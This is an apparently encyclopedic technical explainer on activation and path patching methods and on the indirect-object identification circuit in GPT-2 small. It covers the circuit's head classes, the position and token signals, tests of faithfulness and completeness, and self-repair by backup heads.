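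*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the effect that activation patching measures always includes interactions between components. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, these interactions hide some components and inflate the importance of others, and ranking components one at a time can miss mechanisms that appear only in combination. The interaction terms grow with the distance between the original and patched activations and become negligible where the model is close to linear between the two.

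Interactions between components can be small in practice. When Vig and colleagues summed the effects of changing each head alone, the total was within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a larger gap when they examined earlier work on how GPT models recall facts. That work had restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, which typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. A high peak may therefore come from a group of layers rather than any single one. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and patching groups only if the single effects are small.

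### Testing a whole set of paths

Patching one path at a time finds candidates for a circuit but does not show whether the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. A network of two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the running sum, computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

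The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each route from input to output, so a researcher can feed the original prompt to the routes hypothesized to be important and the counterfactual prompt to the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the full version often impractical.

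Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The account claims that the second-layer head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on a previous-token head. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter and 100% means a perfect match on every example, the three claims together scored 28.2%. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. The score for the claim about keys rose only from about 53% to 56%, which suggests that the head also uses information from further back than one token. Even the expanded account of the field's best-understood mechanism therefore explained only about half of the heads' effect, at least in this model and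 by this strict measure.

### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language of the text, and patching from "The Louvre is in" shows how it handles the landmark. To find what makes it answer with a city instead of a country, one keeps the landmark and patches between prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of". Similarly, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt with "is the leader of" will not reveal the components that respond to political leaders in general, because these respond the same way to both prompts.

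Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of prompt change matters for the indirect-object task. The original study had identified three main heads that copy the right name. When Zhang and Nanda changed S2, the second "John", to "Mary" and patched single heads, they detected at most one of the three. When they changed the names at S1 and IO instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Both experiments are valid, but they trace different information through the model, because changing S2 alters which of the two names is the right answer, while changing S1 and IO alters the names themselves.

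Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes while exploring, because these show what each component tracks. They advise broad changes when testing a finished circuit, which should still work when everything the hypothesis covers is changed. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, avoids this choice by fixing the counterfactual for each prompt, so all methods are tested the same way.

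Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. This method needs no matching prompt, but it can disrupt the model's normal operation. Zhang and Nanda found that the name-copying heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacing S2 with the other name reversed the heads' attention between the two names, as it should on such a sentence. Under noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the values of the heads that steer the name-copying heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas it recovered all of it after a change of name. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda agree.

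### Logit difference or probability

A patching result also depends on the score. The usual one is the logit difference, normalised so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the answer:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt, a patch that brings it to 0 scores 0.5.

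Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to logits, apart from the final rescaling. The same contribution of +2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's initial probability. Accuracy is a worse metric than probability because it attributes the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the right answer over the threshold.

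Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the indirect-object task, 10.7 and 11.10. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 and restored one head at a time, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 before any patch, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it was not detected. When they corrupted the prompt with three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detected. Both heads could still be detected using the logit difference.

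The logit difference can also mislead, because the model favours the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt, and a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately and computing several scores, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. When the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

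### States the model never reaches by itself

All these interventions rely on the patched model being in a state that it could plausibly reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching often violates this condition, even when both prompts are ordinary. Suppose the model's vectors for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from the vector (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Patching one head mixes two prompts in a similar way, because the residual vector then contains contributions from both.

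This is harmless if the unusual part of the vector doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues worry that the vector could instead activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text, and that this pathway could happen to produce the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. They planted such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to models of about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Measuring how far a patched vector lay from the natural ones did not expose the false successes, and on a pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than chance for every model. Patches that used a direction learned by an optimiser were especially prone to the problem. On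 the pronoun task, 81–100% of their successes ran mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range.

Liu and Chen also checked unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, on a verb-agreement task, about 30% of the successes of one kind of learned patch did. The low figure for GPT-2 small is reassuring about the name and year circuits, whose discoverers patched whole components rather than searching for the most effective direction. The check is unreliable, however, when every neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is unusual.

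## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used these tools to work out how GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentence. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they sorted those 26 into seven classes by function. Each head in the circuit acts at a particular token position, and these pairs of head and position make up 1.1% of all such pairs in the model.

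### The task

Every prompt introduces two people in an opening clause, then names one of them again in the main clause. The names come in two orders. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, where A is the right name, B is the repeated one and the last letter stands for the answer. Swapping the first two names gives the order BABA ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). Most of the 15 templates are variations on this sentence, but two describe an argument instead of a gift ("had a long argument, and afterwards John said to").

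*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reran the task with only 16 names. It reports a mean logit difference of 3.73, compared with 3.56 in the original study. The model favored the right name on every prompt, compared with 99.3% of prompts in the original.

The paper originally described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary". A reviewer for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, objected that the experiments measure only whether "Mary" scores higher than "John". The objection has some force, because GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names but not why it produces a name at all. The team clarified this late in the review. On the conference's website, the abstract by Wang and colleagues still says that the task "requires logical reasoning" and counts 28 heads, while the abstract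 in the paper itself omits the phrase and counts 26.

The task is related to anaphora, in which the meaning of one expression depends on an earlier one, as "he" depends on "John" in "John said he was tired". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls it a benchmark for "coreference-like reasoning". Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing. But no pronoun in the prompts refers to either person, though "it" refers to the object in three templates. The giver appears as the same token both times, so a model can solve the task by spotting repetition.

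English grammar offers another way to the answer. If John were also the receiver, the sentence would normally end in "himself", so the receiver must be someone else, and Mary is the only other person around. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to this reasoning. Wang and colleagues summarise what it does in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
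3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit therefore tells us little about how a language model works out whom "he" or "she" refers to.

### Name movers

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits at END, the final "to". Their counterfactual prompts were the ABC sentences, which use three unrelated names.

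Only a few heads had a large effect, all in the last three layers. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads give 0.59 of their attention to the right name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. The team hypothesized that they copy the names they attend to into the output, and so called them name movers.

This pattern might hold only on these prompts, so they also tested whether the heads' weights copy names in general:

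1. Take the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's value and output matrices. This gives what the head would write if it attended to that name and nothing else.
3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the original name is among the top five.

A head's copy score is the share of names that pass the test. All three name movers scored above 95% on 1,000 samples, while an average head scored below 20%. Because the test skips the attention pattern, these scores mean the heads would copy almost any name they attended to. The choice between Mary and John must therefore happen in their attention.

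The test starts after the first MLP because that MLP substantially changes GPT-2 small's token embeddings. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) treats the MLP's output as the model's "effective embedding" for the same reason.

### Negative name movers

Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These two heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. To confirm this, Wang and colleagues computed the copy score with the sign of each head's output reversed. The two heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

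Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces such heads because they make the model less confident, since a language model is penalized heavily in training for being confident and wrong. They did not test this. McDougall and colleagues later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it does a more general job, which they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the score for predicting "love" again, which makes "war" more likely.

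They supported this with three results. In a sample of the completions on which the head mattered most, 80% fitted the description. For about 85% of the vocabulary, the head's weights make the token it attends to one of the ten it suppresses most. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

On the Mary and John prompt, the name movers promote "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses it because it has already appeared. This looks counterproductive here because the repeated word is the right one. There is also some support for the hedging idea, since McDougall and colleagues found that removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They note, however, that this could be a side effect of copy suppression rather than the reason the head exists.

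Negative mover heads work differently in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the model's negative mover head, 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps with the task. Its query also depends on mostly different heads from those that steer the ordinary name movers.

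### S-inhibition heads

To see why the name movers attend to "Mary", Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They had already shown that the values copy names. The keys were unlikely to explain this attention, because information in GPT-2 flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Mary" can't contain anything about a second "John" that comes later. The query, however, comes from END, where the model has processed the whole prompt.

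"Interpretability in the Wild" patched the path from every earlier head to the name movers' queries. Patching the path from head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 caused a large drop in the logit difference.

They then patched all four heads at once, and the name movers' attention shifted from the right name to S1, the first "John". This means that on a normal run the four heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so the team called them S-inhibition heads. These heads attend mainly to S2, the second "John", so they get most of their information there.

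### Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads

The vector at S2 must therefore contain information that distinguishes a repeated name from a new one. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads at S2 to the S-inhibition heads' values, and four heads stood out. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after the first "John", which is "went" in this sentence. The first pattern suggests a head that matches the current token to an earlier copy, and the second is what an induction head does.

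To check the heads' roles, the team ran the usual test for induction heads, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that most raised the logit of the token that came next. The team therefore called 0.1 and 3.0 duplicate-token heads and confirmed 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads.

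Wang and colleagues then looked for the previous-token heads that these induction heads depend on, by patching paths into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects. On the random sequences, these two attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model, which confirmed that they are previous-token heads.

The team found the remaining heads of these classes by patching the S-inhibition heads' keys. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 helped the right answer along this route, but their attention is less clean. Head 5.8 gives less than 0.1 of its attention to the token after S1, although only the first token of the prompt gets more. Head 0.10 did not show up in the random-token test. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention. The team called these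 heads "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads, and guessed that they amplify the work of the others.

Eight backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail, complete the 26.

### Running the circuit forward

Here is how the circuit processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", from the first layer to the last:

1. **Layers 0 and 3, at the second "John".** The duplicate-token heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". They add to the vector at the second "John" the information that this token has occurred before, and where.
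2. **Layers 2 and 4, at "went".** The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John". The vector at "went" now contains the information that "John" came just before.
3. **Layers 5 and 6, at the second "John".** The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, and more weakly 5.8 and 5.9, form a query that matches "preceded by John". They attend to "went" and add more information about the repetition to the vector at the second "John".
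4. **Layers 7 and 8, at the final "to".** The S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and move what has accumulated there to END.
5. **Layers 9 and 10, at the final "to".** This information enters the queries of the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and steers them away from "John". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.
6. **Layers 10 and 11, at the final "to".** The negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but by less than the name movers raised it.

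Steps 1 to 4 of the circuit deal only with John. The circuit never marks Mary as the receiver, and it outputs "Mary" because that is the only name left to copy.

The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", not as a prediction that "went" comes next. Wang and colleagues highlight this use of pointers, in which one head passes on where a piece of information is, rather than the information itself.

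### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or they could pass on its position, so that the name movers avoid the second name in the opening clause, whatever that name is. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal.

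The two signals agree on ordinary prompts, so the team built six datasets that vary them separately. They changed prompts in three ways, alone and in combination: replacing both names with random ones, exchanging the two names in the opening clause, and making the other person the giver. They then patched the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from the altered prompt into a run on the original one.

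The table shows how each dataset changes the Mary and John sentence. $S_{tok}$ is 1 if the repeated name is still John, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is Mary. $S_{pos}$ is 1 if the repeated name comes second in the opening clause, as in the original, and −1 if it comes first.

| Prompt that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | $S_{tok}$ | $S_{pos}$ | Measured logit difference | Formula |
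|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went …, John gave … | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Anna and Paul went …, Paul gave … | 0 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave … | −1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave … | 1 | −1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| When Paul and Anna went …, Paul gave … | 0 | −1 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave … | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

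Inverting only the position signal gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary" (fourth row). Inverting only the token signal halves the logit difference, but "Mary" still has the higher logit (third row). Inverting both makes the model favour "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary", because the name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it.

The last column is the approximation that Wang and colleagues fitted to these results:

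$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

For the unaltered prompt, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, and the measured value is 3.55. With only the position inverted, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99. The paper reports a mean error of 7% of the baseline.

All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding 0.28 to the formula would cut the mean error to about 0.10. Plausibly, the right name has a small advantage that doesn't depend on anything the S-inhibition heads write.

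Otherwise, a simple sum of the position and token signals describes the logit difference fairly well. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is intact, 4.41 when it is random and 4.93 when it is inverted, so the effect of one signal depends little on the other. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

The team patched all four S-inhibition heads together, so the datasets can't show whether some heads specialise in one signal. *MIB* (2025), the benchmark for interpretability methods, later tested how well every subset of the four heads matches each signal. It says the signals had never been disentangled, which overlooks the six datasets but is right about individual heads.

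Wang and colleagues used the same approach to find where the position signal comes from. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which they had altered the position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The token signal probably comes from the vector at S2 itself, which starts out as an embedding of "John".

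### What "position" means

The team could not say exactly what the position signal encodes, but their best guess was the distance between the two mentions of the subject. When they substituted S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal does not encode absolute position in the text.

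Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that the signal instead records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations into a sum of a few directions, in the hope that each direction has a recognisable meaning. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's induction heads, removing any one of three such directions noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated tokens that had first appeared next to the word "and".

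They tested the idea without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts. The first alteration replaced both names, added filler text at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of deleting these outputs. The second alteration only changed "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

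The first result is strong evidence against the distance hypothesis, at least for these two layers. The second shows that "and" matters a lot, but Kissane and colleagues' phrase "solely determined by" the position relative to "and" seems too strong, since 43% of the signal remains without the word. Some of the signal may come from elsewhere, or "alongside" may partly have the same effect. The duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 ran on the original prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure what they contribute.

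The word "and" could get into the signal through the induction heads. The token after the first "John" is "went" in the ABBA order and "and" in the BABA order, so the heads attend to a different word in each case, which alone could make their outputs differ.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) later showed what the signal looks like when it reaches the name movers. It split each head's weight matrices into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to another. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components matched what name mover 9.9 reads far better than the rest did. Deleting the best-matching component usually reduced 9.9's preference for the right name over S1 by 7–14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 made little difference.

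They then replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head with a multiple of one of these directions. On 100 prompts in each name order, increasing the multiple for one component of head 8.10 moved head 9.9's attention away from one position, and decreasing it moved attention away from the other. The replacement contained nothing from the prompt, so the switch could not depend on the content of either name. The keys at the two names must also reflect their order, because otherwise a signal to avoid one position would have nothing to match.

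Patching results call for caution because *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) showed, on this same task, that patching along a single direction can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. When Merullo and colleagues ran the same kind of test, patching only their directions between matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and flipped the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that the earlier study had optimised for the purpose removed 111.5% and flipped the answer in 45.1% of cases. Such a misleading result is less of a worry for Merullo and colleagues because they picked their directions by reading the weights rather than by searching for the largest effect.

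*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Many signals were the same across templates, but the inputs to head 9.9 on ABBA and BABA prompts pointed in roughly opposite directions, which also fits a signal with two opposite ends.

The mechanism is probably not specific to names. On ordinary web text, Merullo and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads most active in places where repetition would be a mistake, such as in lists. After a comma in a list, the heads attend to the items already listed. On a made-up task in which the model has to name the item missing from a second list, setting three of these components by hand raised its accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%.

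### What the account left out

Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because the task depends on moving information between positions. Removing the first MLP, MLP 0, reversed the sign of the logit difference. This is unsurprising if MLP 0 mainly builds the effective embedding, since without it every later head would receive unfamiliar vectors. Removing any single later MLP did little damage, but removing all of them together brought the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore collectively necessary, and the paper doesn't explain what they do. It doesn't study the layer norms either.

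A larger gap is that the circuit explains what the S-inhibition heads pick up at the second "John", but not why they attend there. Patching the path from any single head to their queries had no significant effect, and tracing their keys led only to the three fuzzy heads. The team suspected that many components each contribute a little to the attention pattern, which is the hardest case for a method that tests one path at a time.

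In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split the matrix that produces a head's attention scores into 64 components. They found that a head typically uses 20 or fewer of them for a given pair of tokens, often only two or three. By following only those components back to earlier heads, they traced the circuit without counterfactual prompts. The trace included head 2.8, which Wang and colleagues had not discussed. It attends to the verb ("gave" in the Mary and John sentence) and feeds both 8.6 and the previous-token head 4.11. The S-inhibition heads may therefore depend on the verb as well as on the repeated name. The evidence is modest, because only about half of the heads in the filtered trace were in the original circuit (a precision of 0.52).

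Franco and Crovella also examined the keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Head 9.9 finds the right name using a component of each token's vector that cleanly separates names from other words. Very early heads write the features this component depends on. So the keys mark which tokens are names, and probably their order, while the queries determine which name to avoid.

The last unexplained step is how the duplicate-token and induction heads come to carry position. Wang and colleagues list checks they skipped for lack of time. They did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' query and key matrices detect identical tokens, or whether their value and output matrices copy positional information. They also did not verify the induction heads' behaviour from the weights. Alexandre Variengien, a member of the team, included the encoding of the position signal in a list of open problems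 that accompanies *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, and offered bonus points for explaining how the heads compute it from the positional embeddings.

Later work has clarified some of this. Franco and Crovella found that head 3.0 uses a broad range of its components when it attends to a repeated token, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens, while 4.11 needs essentially one component to find the previous token. Merullo and colleagues found that 3.0 passes information to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. Adding or removing that information in the vector at a name changes which name 9.9 avoids. Neither result explains how the head derives a position from the embeddings, and the work on "and" suggests that this may be the wrong thing to look for in the induction heads.

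## How well the indirect-object account holds up

Before publishing their circuit, Wang and colleagues tested whether its 26 heads do the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it is missing any heads (completeness), and whether any of its heads are unnecessary (minimality). The circuit passed the easier versions of these tests but failed the hardest one. Later tests by other researchers have also had mixed results.

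### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

All three criteria use the score $F(C)$, the average logit difference on the indirect-object prompts when every attention head outside the circuit $C$ outputs its average over the ABC prompts. The MLPs keep running normally, so in practice the circuit is 26 heads plus all 12 MLPs. The whole model's score, $F(M)$, is 3.56.

Faithfulness is the gap between the two:

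$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still be only part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that work side by side, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness, although the model uses $C_2$ as well. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch this. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the following gap should be small:

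$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. The circuit and the model should still behave alike after losing the same components.

| Proposed circuit | Components removed from both | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $C_1$ | $C_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
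| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | $C_1$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Minimality guards against padding the list. Each component $v$ needs some set $K$ of other components for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ matters because of redundancy. In the example, removing one head of $C_1$ from the full circuit changes nothing, because $C_2$ still produces the behaviour. Removing the same head after $C_2$ has been removed destroys the behaviour, so the head belongs in the circuit.

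All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Wang and colleagues chose $K$ separately for each head, usually the other heads in its class, and counted any change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference as a pass. Some heads passed by a wide margin. For instance, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing 8.10 lowered the circuit's score from 1.01 to 0.24. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 only moved the score from 0.45 to 0.41. The appendix table for this test implies that the intact circuit scores 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's score, not 87%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

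Completeness is the hardest criterion to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The team first removed random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuit, and the gaps between the two were small. They then searched greedily, adding one head at a time to the removed set $K$ to make the gap as large as possible. This search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One such set consisted of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous-token head 2.2. Most of the sets mixed classes, and the team could not say what they revealed about the parts missing from the circuit. A greedy search tries only a fraction of the subsets, so there may be larger gaps.

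Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a naive one, which helps in interpreting the 87% figure. The naive circuit had 13 heads: all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, both previous-token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. The full circuit's 13 further heads, which include the negative and backup name movers, made the average score worse, but they made the circuit behave much more like the model when random heads or whole classes of heads were removed from both. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, the two circuits did about equally badly.

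### The heads that take over

The team discovered the need to test for completeness by accident. They removed name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together to check that they had found every name mover, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the model without these heads to see which others now wrote the answer.

Several heads that had contributed little before had become the main contributors. The negative name movers also reduced the model's preference for the right answer less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it. So the model recovered partly because other heads contributed more towards "Mary" and partly because of this change in the negative name movers.

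Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers by taking the heads that were in no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like the main name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 9.7 and 11.2 attend mostly to the subject. Swapping in other backup heads made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The circuit's total of 26 heads therefore depends partly on the threshold.

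The team guessed that the model has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off part of the network at each step, so the network has to keep working when some of it is missing. This is plausible for GPT-2, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. People have also reported backup heads in GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout.

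Copy suppression explains more specifically why the negative heads change. If the name movers no longer write "Mary", head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, so its opposition shrinks without any mechanism built for repair. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in Pythia-160M, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small. Its negative heads became less negative when the researchers removed its name movers. The backup heads that actively copy names may likewise have other main functions and help here only by coincidence, but nobody has shown this.

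Self-repair makes it hard to tell which heads matter. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, so that Suzy's throw decides whether the bottle breaks.

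For a language model, this means patching a group of heads while pinning some components after it to the values they had on the original prompt, so that they cannot compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pinned components witnesses. They average over many choices of witnesses, since researchers rarely know in advance which ones to pin. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the effects were:

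| Group patched | Nothing pinned | Averaged over sets of pinned components |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

With nothing pinned, the backup heads appear about five times as important as the heads they back up. Pinning reverses the order, which then matches the roles Wang and colleagues assigned.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built an automated search that scores sets of heads, with optional pinning. Across three models and five tasks, its rankings were better on average than those of faster approximate methods, and scoring heads in sets helped on every model. But on GPT-2 small, its scores were nearly always within a few hundredths of those from patching one head at a time, and pinning all the eligible witnesses lowered its scores. So in this model, self-repair distorts the picture of what each group of heads does more than it distorts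 the ranking of single heads.

### Prompts designed to fool the model

An account of a mechanism should also predict when the mechanism will fail. If GPT-2 small finds the receiver by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions the receiver again. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day (the inserted sentence), and John then gives milk to someone the model has to name. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the giver's name instead, so that John appeared three times and Mary once.

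| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the receiver | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the explanation that any extra sentence confuses the model. The prediction held, and this result is the most direct evidence that the model relies on repetition.

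The evidence has limits. The team acknowledged that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the prompts they used to derive the circuit.

The model also fails less often than the simple version of the account suggests. Both names occur twice in the altered prompt, so a model that removed every repeated name would have no name left. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name 77% of the time. Something missing from the three-step summary of the circuit must help it, perhaps the order of the mentions or their grammatical roles.

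### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the circuit makes the same ones. They reasoned that an explanation of how the model behaves should cover its mistakes, which an average score can hide.

The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts generated from the 15 templates, or 0.9%. A test of the circuit used all 884 and a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model got right, and measured how often the circuit and the model chose the same name. There are only two names to choose from, so when the two agree on a mistake, the circuit also prefers the giver.

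| Replacement for heads outside the circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over ABC prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Output from one ABC prompt (resampling) | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
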